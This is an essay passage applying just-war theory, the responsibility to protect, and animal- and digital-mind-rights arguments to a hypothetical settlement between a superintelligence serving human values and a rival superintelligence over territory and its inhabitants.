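Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would not rule out any settlement in advance. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two factions racing to build the AI that will control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each faction has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

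The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. Some copies of everything would remain, and robots or simulations that cannot suffer could replace some of the lost wildlife. If each side considers this about 60% as good as total victory, each is guaranteed 60% of that value instead of an expected 50%.

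The gain from a settlement comes from differences in what the two sides care about most. But Tomasik notes that some agents would rather gamble than settle. If an agent values a giant brain in proportion to the square of its size, a 50% chance of getting all the matter in reach is worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half.

The scores of 60 measure how satisfied the factions are. The remaining 40% of the suffering animals get nothing from the deal, and Tomasik acknowledges that bargains reflect power rather than fairness. One can judge a settlement from the inhabitants' side by comparing the expected number of victims.

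Let N be the number of sentient beings alive now, s the share of them that the settlement cedes, and f the chance that protection fails. Let q be the chance of losing a war, and W the expected number of additional beings the fighting would harm. Then

expected victims under the settlement = s × f × N

expected victims in a war = q × N + W

Suppose 10 billion beings are alive, the settlement cedes a fifth of them, and protection has a 50% chance of failing. The settlement then has 1 billion expected victims. If the chance of losing a war is 30% and the fighting would add 1 billion victims, the war has 4 billion expected victims. Even if protection were certain to fail, the settlement would have 2 billion.

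The comparison changes if peace lets the rival create many new beings. In the earlier example, 100 star systems are at stake, a settlement gives the rival 40 of them, and a war would ruin 40. Suppose now that the winner of the war takes all the other 60. Suppose also that the rival would create 10 billion beings in each system it held, and that they would all suffer unless protective terms prevented it.

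Under the settlement, the rival's 40 systems could hold 400 billion new beings. With an even chance that protection fails, 200 billion of them are expected victims, in addition to 1 billion from the existing population. A victorious rival would create new beings too, so counting only the 4 billion victims from the existing population makes war look far better than it is. The rival would have 60 systems and no terms to restrain it, which adds 180 billion expected victims at a 30% chance of defeat.

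| Beings counted | Chance that protection fails | Expected victims under settlement | Expected victims in war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing only | 50% | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Existing and new | 50% | 201 billion | 184 billion |
| Existing and new | 40% | 161 billion | 184 billion |

In the second row, war has fewer expected victims than the settlement. The settlement again has fewer when better protection cuts the chance of failure to 40%. The break-even point is about 46%. It hardly depends on how many beings fit in a star system, because more room raises the totals on both sides. War has fewer expected victims when the territory the rival gets by agreement, multiplied by the chance that protection fails there, exceeds the territory it would win in a war, multiplied by its chance of winning.

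The table leaves out any good outcomes. The settlement secures 60 systems for the side that serves human values, while a 70% chance of winning 60 would yield 42 on average. Someone who cares greatly about the good lives the extra 18 systems could hold might accept the settlement even in the second row, though someone who thinks preventing suffering comes first would probably not.

### Handing people over and leaving them behind

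The table makes no distinction between people the protector hands to the rival and people the protector fails to rescue, but many people think handing someone over is worse. Yalta involved both, since the Western Allies could not drive the Red Army out of Poland but did hand former prisoners to the Soviets. Biggar similarly sets stricter conditions for actively helping a cruel ruler than for acquiescing. The help must be reluctant and minimal, it must serve an important enough good, and the consequences of refusing must be too severe.

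One could give extra weight to each victim the protector hands over. In the first row of the table, each of these victims would have to count more than four times as much as a victim of the war before the settlement looked worse. The argument for extra weight also applies to war, because a side that chooses to fight will kill bystanders itself.

An obligation to send back people who escape would be especially hard to defend, because it requires the protector to take part in the cruelty. A settlement can leave people on the rival's side because nobody can reach them, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who has already got out. Margalit calls the clause of the United States Constitution that required the return of runaway slaves "particularly hideous". In the treaty of Hudaybiyya, made in 628 with the Quraysh, the tribe that controlled Mecca, Muhammad agreed to turn back anyone who joined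 him without a guardian's permission. Margalit says Muhammad later refused to return women who had come to him, and restored only their dowries.

### Whose consent?

Margalit says that the victims of a rotten compromise are usually not parties to it. Czechoslovakia's representatives came to Munich, but the four powers did not let them take part or even present their case. In 2009, when a questioner suggested that this exclusion was a sign of a rotten compromise, Margalit agreed that most rotten compromises come at a third party's expense, though lack of consent is not part of the definition.

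The worked example shows why consent matters. Counting only the 10 billion existing beings and assuming the risks are spread evenly, war would give each a 40% chance of becoming a victim. The average risk under the settlement is 10%, so everyone would have reason to accept it before knowing where the border would run. Once the border is drawn, 8 billion face no risk and the other 2 billion face a 50% risk, so those 2 billion would be safer with war. The settlement could win a referendum by four to one even if everyone it put at risk voted against it.

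If better terms brought the risk in ceded territory below 40%, even the 2 billion people there would be safer than in a war. Requiring this is a stricter test than comparing total harm, which favoured the settlement even when protection was sure to fail. It is also fairer, because it stops the majority from making itself safer by putting everyone else in more danger. Some of the 2 billion might still refuse, and a vote by their neighbours would not count as their consent. Letting individuals leave before the handover would respect their choice better.

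Animals cannot vote on a settlement, and some digital minds might not understand what they were voting on. Someone else would have to bargain for them. The superintelligence that serves human values has a conflict of interest, because the humans it protects gain from concessions made at others' expense. A separate advocate could at least insist that each group fare no worse under the settlement than it would in a war.

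Many beings who do not exist yet would never exist if the two sides fought, so an advocate cannot ask whether a settlement leaves them worse off than a war would. But if their lives would be so bad that it would be better not to create them, the advocate can refuse terms that let the rival do so.

Signing may also deprive those left behind of a possible rescuer. Margalit argues that if Under-Dog takes Butter when it could have had Bread, it loses its right to go to war for Bread later, though outsiders might still be justified in intervening to protect human rights. If the two superintelligences were the only powers within reach, no outsiders could intervene. A signatory that wanted to keep any right of rescue would have to write it into the settlement.

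## Does sovereignty shield what a ruler does at home?

International law already gives states a right to be left alone, so they do not have to bargain for one. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to international peace. Nardin notes in *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention* that the Charter, taken literally, forbids even armed intervention to protect human rights, although a much older tradition allowed force for more than self-defence.

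Once a settlement had drawn a border, a rival superintelligence might claim the same protection and argue that any attempt to rescue its subjects would be aggression. Whether that claim would be fair depends on what the rule is for.

### Why leave a bad government alone?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that outsiders can seldom give a people freedom. People who have not struggled for free institutions may not value them enough to defend them, and a government that foreigners install may soon need their help to stay in power. Walzer (2007), in *Mill's "A Few Words on Non-Intervention"*, recalls that nearly every American political and military leader repeated a version of this argument during the Vietnam War.

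Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, wrote the best-known modern defence of the rule. In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) answers four critics who said his earlier book protected tyrants. He says that foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its people accept their government, so they should presume a "fit" between people and government and expect citizens to resist an invasion.

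A government that does not represent its people can still be one that foreign states must treat as legitimate. Its people may rebel, but they may also decide that rebellion is too dangerous or that the government is tolerable. An invader takes that decision away from them. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost a campaign in 1978 and won another in 1979. In between, they had to broaden their coalition and commit to a particular kind of government. Walzer argues that a foreign army rescuing them in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and chosen the new regime itself.

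Walzer also imagines an Algeria ruled by a brutal religious dictatorship with deep local roots. Sweden has a chemical that, if put in the water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. Nobody would die or feel any loss, but Walzer is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics have value for them. A superintelligence that served human values might be able to do something like this, so avoiding the bloodshed that interventions usually cause could not be its only reason for restraint.

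Walzer's critics think this gives governments too much protection. David Luban, for example, holds that a proportionate war can be just if it defends "socially basic" rights, meaning security and subsistence, against any government that violates them. Walzer objects that, in practice, the licence to wage such wars would go to the officials of foreign states, who have interests of their own.

History supports that suspicion. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, claiming to protect an oppressed minority. Mill, after a career in the East India Company, defended British conquests in India and exempted peoples he called barbarians from the rule against interference. A superintelligence could easily make Mill's argument about humans, so the side that serves human values has its own reasons to want a strong rule.

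### Where the defence runs out

Even Walzer allows intervention when a government massacres or enslaves its own people, and in 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of them. In these cases, foreigners should presume that the government does not fit the community, or that no community is left for it to fit. Walzer writes that slaves take no part in any process of self-determination. He also holds that outsiders may help a nation in active revolt against an empire, and may enter a civil war to counter another foreign power that has already joined it. He excludes "ordinary" oppression because, by democratic standards, most states in history have been oppressive.

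In the Carnegie Council's *Michael Doyle on Nonintervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), Doyle, a political scientist and former adviser to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, distinguishes overriding the rule against intervention from disregarding it. Outsiders override the rule when it applies but something else matters more, such as their own survival or stopping an endless, deadly civil war. They disregard it when there is no self-determination to respect, because a people being slaughtered or a small nation ruled by a larger one is not governing itself.

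The distinction affects what a neighbour would have to justify in order to intervene. If the rival's sovereignty were real but could be outweighed, the neighbour would need to show that the abuses were grave enough to outweigh it. If the rival never had that kind of sovereignty, the neighbour would owe it no deference, but would still have to justify the harm an intervention would do.

### Sovereignty with conditions

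On a stricter view, a ruler's right to be left alone always depends on respect for the basic rights of those it rules. The political theorist Simon Caney has worked this out in some detail. Cochrane and Cooke (2016), in *'Humane Intervention'*, who extend the theory to animals, summarise its four premises:

- Interventions can sometimes succeed by ethically acceptable means.
- All individuals have morally relevant interests and rights.
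- Those rights give outsiders positive duties to protect them, as well as duties not to violate them.
- No political regime has a right to rule unless it respects those rights.

The premise about success requires only that some intervention could work, even if every past attempt failed. The premise about duties is more demanding, because it gives everyone some duty to strangers who are suffering. Someone who thinks that people owe strangers nothing beyond leaving them alone will reject that premise, and therefore the theory.

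The premises show only that intervention can be justified in principle. A particular intervention must also meet five conditions from the just war tradition. It needs a just cause and a reasonable chance of success. The intervener must have seriously considered "less awful measures", though it need not try ones that are bound to fail. The intervention must not do more harm than it prevents, and a legitimate authority must approve it.

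If a rival enslaved a human population, that would immediately be a just cause for intervention. The other conditions would be much harder to meet. By assumption, nobody can overrule this rival without unacceptable harm, so it is doubtful that an intervention would succeed or be proportionate. It might also lack proper authority, because if only two great powers exist, no third party can approve it and each power would be judging its own case. On Caney's theory, then, a neighbour might be wrong to attack a rival even if that rival had no right to rule.

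### What could give a superintelligence a right to rule?

The rival's authority might rest on consent. If the inhabitants of a region voted to live under the rival, those who voted for it would have accepted its authority, at least if they understood what they were accepting. Beings born or created later would not have voted. But hardly anyone alive today has explicitly consented to a state either, which is why many theorists ask what ideal citizens would agree to. According to Cochrane and Cooke, a standard answer is that such citizens would accept an authority that protects their human rights or makes a sufficient effort to do so. Whether a rival passed that test would depend on how it treated its inhabitants.

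Instrumental theories value political institutions only insofar as they protect rights, so they reach much the same result without any contract. Under either theory, a superintelligence could in principle rule humans legitimately, depending on its record of protecting rights rather than on whether it is artificial.

Walzer's presumption does not help the rival, because it depends on facts about human government. Walzer reasons that soldiers and police officers, who come from families and villages, will not fight for long unless their regime has some social support, so a dictatorship that survives a long insurrection must have some. A superintelligence that polices its territory with robots could survive forever without any. It also did not grow out of the inhabitants' history or culture. It looks more like what Mill called a foreign yoke, which he did not think the rule against intervention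 protected.

The settlement gives the rival claims against the party that signed it, but no authority over the inhabitants, who did not sign. The signatory may still have to keep a promise not to invade, for the sake of peace. The rival might also claim the digital minds it creates as its own, but creating them does not make it their owner, just as parents do not own their children.

There are several reasons for restraint even if the rival has no right to rule. An intervention could start a war that killed the people it was supposed to save. Outsiders might also misread what was happening in the rival's territory. And if one side used a principle to justify crossing the border, the other could use it too. Yudkowsky's Super Happy People wanted to reform humans as well as Babyeaters, and a rival with unfamiliar values might find something in human territory that it considered urgent to stop.

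The inhabitants may also have a community of their own. Suppose the rival took a tenth of a human city's electricity but otherwise left the city alone. Its people could govern themselves, and an intervention that overturned their institutions would wrong them even if it didn't wrong the rival. Walzer's rule would then protect the city from both superintelligences, but it would not protect a warehouse of digital workers who had never been allowed to form a community.

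Another of Walzer's reasons to tolerate separate powers is that a single global authority would leave nowhere to flee and no alternatives to compare it with. This supports having a border, but it is a poor argument for letting the rival close it, since those inside would then be unable to flee.

### The responsibility to protect

In the 1990s, governments had to decide whether to accept such exceptions in international practice. After failures in Rwanda and Bosnia and a disputed war over Kosovo, Canada set up a commission under Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, replaced talk of a "right to intervene" with two duties. Governments must protect their own populations, and if they cannot or will not, the wider community of states must do so.

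The commission reserved military action for actual or threatened large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing. The loss of life could result from a state's action or its failure to act. An intervention also had to have the right intention, be a last resort, use proportionate means and have a reasonable chance of success. The Security Council was to authorise it, but the commission warned that if the Council did nothing in a shocking case, concerned states might not rule out acting by themselves.

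Governments accepted a narrower version at the UN's 2005 World Summit, in text reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*. In paragraph 138, each state accepts responsibility for protecting its own people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, states declare themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people. These commitments are political and created no new legal duty.

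UN officials later divided the doctrine into three "pillars": each state's duty to its own population, other states' duty to help it, and collective action when it fails. Only the third is legally doubtful. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* explains that the Charter allows enforcement against threats to international peace, but abuses inside one country do not clearly count as such threats. It says the doctrine both permits intervention and restricts it, because states agreed to more reasons for using force but insisted that only the Council could approve it.

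Limiting the doctrine to four crimes could exclude harm done by an indifferent ruler. In 2008, when a cyclone devastated Myanmar and its government seemed to be doing too little, France's foreign minister asked whether the doctrine applied. According to Doyle, many observers thought it did not, because the government was not harming its people intentionally. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a superintelligence that boiled the oceans to cool its factories could kill every human in its territory without that intent. A court might still call this a crime against humanity if the superintelligence knew what would happen. The 2001 commission's test would fit such a ruler better, because it covered loss of life from action or inaction.

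### From Rwanda to Syria

In about a hundred days in 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The UN had around 2,500 peacekeepers there when the killing began. Two weeks later, after Rwandan soldiers had murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. Rwanda's government held a seat on the Council at the time, and its representatives argued that the crisis was a domestic matter.

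In 1993, the Council declared the besieged Bosnian town of Srebrenica a "safe area". UN planners estimated that deterring attacks on Bosnia's six safe areas would take 34,000 more troops, but the Council chose an option with 7,600. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica from a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Many had gone there because the UN had told them it was protected. Promising protection without enough force to provide it can be worse than promising nothing, if people stay because of the promise.

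NATO did use force over Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority, bombing Serbian and other Yugoslav targets for 78 days in 1999 without the Council's approval. During the bombing, Serbian forces killed roughly 10,000 Kosovo Albanians and drove about 850,000 out of the province. Most of the refugees went home soon after Serbian forces withdrew, but around 200,000 Serbs and Roma then fled. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. An independent commission called the war "illegal but legitimate". Doyle considers intervention a reasonable response but criticises high-altitude bombing, which protected NATO's pilots but put Serbian civilians at greater risk.

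In Libya, the Council authorised force against a functioning government under the doctrine for the first time. On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's army approached the rebel city of Benghazi, it passed Resolution 1973, which allowed "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. The vote was ten to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. NATO and its partners bombed Libya until October, when rebels killed Gaddafi. The country then broke up among militias and rival governments, and a second civil war began in 2014. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that an intervention to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

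Russia and China cited Libya when they blocked action on Syria, where the government had begun shooting protesters that same spring. Russia vetoed more than a dozen draft resolutions over the next decade, though it was also defending an ally and might have vetoed them without the Libyan precedent. The UN human rights office estimates that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years. Foreign powers intervened repeatedly, including Russia on the government's side, but the Council never authorised force to protect civilians from Bashar al-Assad's government. A rebel offensive overthrew Assad in December 2024.

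### Do interventions save lives?

These cases cannot show what would have happened otherwise. *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (Matthew Krain, 2005) compared episodes of mass killing between 1955 and 1997. Interventions that directly challenged the killers or helped their victims made the killing more likely to slow or stop. Impartial interventions seemed to have no effect.

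In *Armed Intervention and Civilian Victimization in Intrastate Conflicts*, which covers civil wars in general, Reed Wood, Jacob Kathman and Stephen Gent (2012) found that governments killed about 40% more civilians when outsiders intervened on the rebels' side. The two results are compatible, because a government already trying to exterminate a group has little left to threaten that group with, whereas one fighting an ordinary civil war can become much more brutal as it starts to lose. By that reasoning, attacking a rival that merely exploits its inhabitants could harm them more than attacking one that is already killing them.

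Peacekeepers have a better record. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) found that civilian deaths in African conflicts fell substantially as the UN sent more troops and police. But peacekeepers normally arrive with the government's consent. The equivalent in a settlement would be protectors the rival had agreed to admit.

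In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the prospect of rescue can itself cause atrocities. Moral hazard is economists' term for when protection against a risk encourages people to take it. Kuperman argues that Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders took up arms against much stronger opponents because they expected foreign help. Hashim Thaçi, a leader of the Kosovo rebels, later acknowledged that the rebels had known their attacks would bring reprisals against civilians.

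The mechanism does not require rescue to be likely. Suppose a group values victory at 100 and defeat at −50, so rebellion is worthwhile if its chance of winning is above one in three. Alone, it would win 20% of the time, and with foreign help 80%. If it puts the chance of help at q, its overall chance of winning is

0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.2 + 0.6q

This exceeds one in three once q is above about 22%. At 25%, the group rebels and still loses 65% of the time, usually because no one intervenes.

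Kuperman (2013) applies a related argument to Libya in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* Gaddafi's forces had nearly won by mid-March 2011, and Kuperman says they had not massacred civilians in the towns they retook. He estimates that NATO's intervention made the war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier. This assumes that Gaddafi would have spared Benghazi and that the rebellion would have ended there. Defenders of the intervention point to Syria, where NATO did not intervene against a government facing a similar uprising and the war lasted more than thirteen years.

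In *On the Limits of Moral Hazard*, Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams (2012) reply to the broader argument. If hopes of rescue were an important cause of rebellion, conflicts and atrocities should have become more common as the norm of intervention gained support, but they find no such rise. People also rebel for many other reasons, and the record gives them little reason to expect help. In *The Road to Hell?*, Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus (2013) model how expected intervention can both encourage rebels and deter a government from committing atrocities. In their model, the encouragement is a smaller problem if the outsider does not favour the rebels' cause.

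In ceded territory, the outside superintelligence would plainly favour the human inhabitants, whose values it shares. They might rise up in the hope that it would intervene, and the rival could crush them long before help arrived. A vague promise of rescue would therefore be dangerous. It would be safer either to state exactly what would trigger intervention, and be prepared to act on it, or to tell the inhabitants truthfully that no help will come.

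### The doctrine after twenty years

Governments still affirm the responsibility to protect, but with diminishing results. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2025 Report on R2P* (2025) reports that atrocity crimes have increased around the world despite the 2005 commitment. When the General Assembly debated the doctrine that summer, many powerful members spoke against it, according to IPS's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025).

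The Assembly returned to the subject on 6 July 2026. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) reports that 50 states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026) reports a statement by Secretary-General António Guterres that the world had faced more than 120 conflicts in 2025 and that responses often came "too little, too late".

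Sudan is a bleak example because Darfur, its western region, was an early test. Doyle recalls that something very like a genocide was under way there in 2003 and 2004, when outside powers commissioned a study. By the time the study came out, about a year later, the situation had become far more confused. In April 2023, war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias responsible for much of the earlier killing. The Security Council demanded in June 2024 that the group end its siege of El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. Five months later, Russia vetoed a resolution calling for a nationwide halt to the fighting. The paramilitaries took El Fasher in October 2025 and killed thousands of people.

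No intervention force followed. *And that's a wrap at UNGA* (deHahn, 2026) reports that when the General Assembly's annual debate closed in September 2026, the Assembly's president listed Sudan among the persistent conflicts that had frustrated speakers. *At the U.N. General Assembly, Competition May Outdo Cooperation* (Gowan, Forti and Sekijima, 2026) describes the UN as short of money and politically irrelevant to some of the world's major crises.

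A veto was only part of the problem in Sudan. Nobody was willing to send troops, even though the country has no nuclear weapons and its army and the paramilitaries were already exhausting each other. An outside power can have the right and the strength to intervene and still lack a strong enough motive. A superintelligence built to care about distant strangers might have that motive, but it would also have to care about the people at home whom a war would endanger.

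### Rulers too strong to stop

Serbia, Libya and the other governments that outsiders have attacked on humanitarian grounds were much weaker than their attackers. States with nuclear weapons have not faced such attacks. A few months after NATO's war over Kosovo, Russia bombarded Grozny, the capital of its breakaway region of Chechnya, and left much of the city in ruins. Western governments protested, but none proposed military action against Russia.

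Great powers can often avoid even criticism. In August 2022, the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, can also veto action against their friends. Russia did so for Syria, and the United States has vetoed several resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza.

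The 2001 commission thought that the requirement of a reasonable chance of success would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the UN Security Council or other major power, even if every other condition were met, because an attack would be likely to set off a larger war. It conceded that this was a double standard, but did not think that being unable to help some people was a reason to abandon those who could be helped.

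Estimates of the lives an intervention would save and lose usually support the commission. Doyle describes the decision as weighing expected benefits against expected harms, but warns that nobody can really make it by feeding numbers into a computer. Suppose an intervention has an even chance of saving 800,000 people and would kill 20,000. Against a weak state, it would save an expected 380,000 lives on balance. If the target had nuclear weapons, and the intervention carried a 1% chance of a war that killed 100 million, the expected death toll would rise by a million, which is more than the number of people the intervention could save.

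A rival superintelligence strong enough to win territory by agreement would be in the nuclear power's position. Its neighbour would have signed because war was too destructive, and war would still be too destructive if the rival began to mistreat its subjects. The exemption might weaken if the number of victims grew enormously. If hundreds of billions of digital minds were suffering across the border, even a small chance of freeing them could outweigh the harm of a terrible war. But the rival could foresee this and would have reason to arm itself further or strike first.

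The rival would also have reason to refuse any terms that left it defenceless. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later Western aircraft helped to overthrow its government. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a way to prepare Libya for invasion. The rival would probably reject protective terms that depended on it becoming weak enough to punish, so its neighbour would have to make it beneficial for the rival to keep them.

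## Are animals and digital minds owed the same protection as humans?

Negotiators would also have to decide whom the terms should protect. Most of the sentient beings in ceded territory would probably not be human, yet the law and history of humanitarian intervention deal almost entirely with humans.

Cochrane and Cooke extend the theory to "humane intervention", meaning coercive intervention in a state to stop violations of animals' basic rights. They focus on military force because it is the hardest kind to justify. They think such a war could be justified in principle, but not by any state today.

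### From human rights to animal rights

Cochrane and Cooke argue that all four of Caney's premises hold for animals as well as humans. They cite the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society as evidence that interventions can work. Its activists have stopped some whaling by sabotaging ships in harbour, boarding them and obstructing them at sea. If a private group can do this, states presumably could too.

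The premise about rights needs more argument. On this account, every sentient being has interests, and an interest becomes a right when it is strong enough to impose duties on others. Animals are said to have two interests this strong. The first is an interest in not suffering, which most states already recognise in their laws against cruelty. The second is an interest in staying alive, because many animals can look forward to at least the near future, such as their next meal, and would miss out on later pleasures if they died. Either right can give way to a stronger claim, just as a cabin owner's property right gives way when a hiker caught in a blizzard needs to break in for shelter.

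The duty to help strangers extends to animals in the same way. Protecting people from torture takes money, training and oversight, and Cochrane and Cooke see no reason why protecting animals should be different.

The last premise concerns the right to rule. Instrumental theories of that right extend to animals if animals count as individuals with rights. Consent theories are harder to extend, since a hen cannot consent. Cochrane and Cooke reply that a social contract can cover those who could not have made it. The philosopher John Rawls thought his hypothetical contract covered infants and people with severe mental disabilities, whose inability to take part is a matter of luck. Some theorists say that being born a hen is a matter of luck too. The comparison seems doubtful, because most infants will become able to consent and no hen ever could. But only one of the two theories has to be right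 for the premise to hold.

This reasoning does not depend on biology. A digital mind that could suffer would have the same interest in not suffering, and a simulated person with plans for next year would have a strong interest in staying alive.

### Why no state may yet go to war for animals

Cochrane and Cooke argue that just cause for humane intervention exists everywhere. The United States alone slaughters more than nine billion land animals a year. Such intervention is harder to justify on grounds of proportionality and legitimate authority.

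Proportionality is hard to satisfy because an invasion endangers people. Cochrane and Cooke deny that humans have greater moral worth than other sentient beings, but they think most humans have more to lose by dying because they have long-term projects and closer psychological ties to their future selves. A war to save animals' lives is therefore less likely to be proportionate than a war to save human lives. But they think great apes, whales and dolphins may have minds complex enough to count as persons, so preventing a massacre like the annual dolphin hunt at Taiji, Japan, might justify some risk to humans. They also think outsiders might be justified in shutting down industrial slaughter on an enormous scale if this threatened only a few people.

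This argument is about killing more than suffering. A settlement could follow it by protecting all sentient beings equally from suffering and giving persons, whether human, animal or digital, extra protection from killing.

The condition of legitimate authority cannot currently be met. No international body is responsible for protecting animals' rights, and the existing treaties on animals mostly concern endangered species or human health. A group of states could try to authorise an intervention, as some theorists propose for human rights emergencies. But every state violates animals' rights on a massive scale, so Cochrane and Cooke think none has the moral standing to authorise a war against another for doing the same.

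Cochrane and Cooke accept the objection that stopping some abuse is better than stopping none, even if a hypocrite does it, but reply that states should nearly always start at home, where they understand the causes better and do not have to fight a foreign army. This is a good reason not to start such wars, but a weaker reason to think that hypocrites lack authority, since a state that could easily stop a foreign massacre tomorrow might need decades to reform its own farms.

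Their most radical conclusion is that all states lack legitimacy because of how they treat animals, and so are in principle liable to intervention. A rival superintelligence could use this argument against its neighbour. If it had no animals in its territory, and had not killed any to bring that about, it would satisfy this part of the test better than any human government does.

### Can a side that farms animals demand protection for them?

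The superintelligence that serves human values might ask its rival never to farm animals or abuse digital workers. If the humans it serves still eat meat and run AI systems that may be sentient, the rival could accuse it of demanding protections that it does not itself provide.

Even if the accusation of hypocrisy is fair, it may not be a good reason to refuse. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen separates the truth of a criticism from the critic's standing to make it. Someone who has committed a wrong may be in no position to condemn others for it, but it is still wrong. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and soon sent warships to intercept slave ships off West Africa, although slavery remained legal in most of its colonies until 1834. The captives on the slave ships had as strong a claim to rescue as they would have had if British planters had owned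 no slaves.

The human side is also in a better position when it negotiates than when it invades, because the rival would be agreeing to the terms and nobody would need prior authority over it. Cochrane and Cooke's objection would become serious if the rival broke the agreement and the human side wanted to go to war to protect the rival's animals while treating its own no better.

Humans could still have to concede more if they ask the rival to ban factory farming while practicing it themselves. The rival might accept a ban only if it bound both sides, and humans would then have to change their diet or offer something extra for a one-sided ban. A mutual ban would clearly be better for the animals.

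Existing animal welfare law would be a poor model for protecting animals and digital minds in ceded territory. Stucki (2021), in *Beyond Animal Warfare Law*, compares it to the law of war, because both prohibit unnecessary suffering and try to make violence more humane without ending it. But humans also have peacetime rights and rules against starting wars, and animals have little equivalent to either. A rival that prohibited only unnecessary suffering could defend almost any cruelty as necessary for production.

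A mutual rule about digital minds could conflict with human safety. Kathleen Finlinson, a co-founder of the research group Eleos, says in *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare* that controlling an AI with its own goals is probably bad for it, because control frustrates those goals. Finlinson thinks control can still be justified as self-defence, and that a peaceful transition to superintelligence would do more for digital minds in the long run.

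The sharpest conflict is over switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that American law could allow an off-switch even for an AI with a right to continued existence, if using it suspended the AI reversibly and saved its state. Permanent deletion would be harder to defend. A settlement could adopt the same distinction, but it would also need the regular safety reviews that Alexander and Simon require. Without them, the rival could suspend a whole population forever by claiming it was a precaution.

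### Wild animals

Most theories of intervention assume that someone is violating someone else's rights. A wild animal that starves or dies of parasites may suffer as much as one on a farm, but often no one is to blame, and such suffering would have existed long before the rival took over.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form sovereign communities. Domesticated animals depend on humans and should be their fellow citizens, but wild animals can find food, avoid danger and raise their young without help. Predation and hunger might be signs that a human society had failed, but Donaldson and Kymlicka do not see them that way among wild animals, which have learned to live with both as normal conditions. Humans should therefore stay out of wild habitats and stop damaging them. Humans may still help in ways that do not undermine the animals' independence,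 such as rescuing an individual or averting a disaster that would destroy the community.

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013) that respect for sovereignty is no reason to abandon wild animals, most of which die very young. Many species have enormous numbers of offspring. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs over a lifetime and the population is stable, on average only two of the young survive to replace their parents. Even if just one in a hundred lives long enough to feel anything, about 10,000 sentient young die for every two that grow up. Horta thinks outsiders would not hesitate to help a human community in that condition.

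Donaldson and Kymlicka have a stronger case for wolves or elephants than for fish. Many wolves and elephants live for years and learn from their elders, while a fish that dies in its first week has hardly had a chance to run its own life. But nobody yet knows how to reduce suffering across an ocean without risking something worse, though a superintelligence might work out how. For now, Horta's argument supports research more clearly than large-scale intervention.

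A settlement that only required the rival to end all suffering in its territory would be dangerous, because the easiest way to comply might be to kill every wild animal, painlessly if the terms required it. This would violate the right to life that Cochrane and Cooke defend, and it would destroy the communities that Donaldson and Kymlicka want to protect. Some people who think most wild lives are not worth living might still welcome it.

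Keeping inhabited planets out of the rival's share would be safer. A rival that cares only about matter and energy should be willing to swap Earth for a lifeless planet of similar size. Where that is impossible, the terms could forbid the rival from making the animals' lives worse and could give the other side the right to study the animals and help them later. The terms could also bar the rival from stocking new planets with wildlife or simulating evolution in ways that cause suffering. Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument gives little reason to oppose those bans, because no existing community would lose its independence.

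### Could software suffer?

Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, so they cannot settle whether a digital mind could suffer. A computer could be conscious if consciousness depends on the right kind of computation, but if it depends on being alive, software that behaved exactly like a person in agony might feel nothing.

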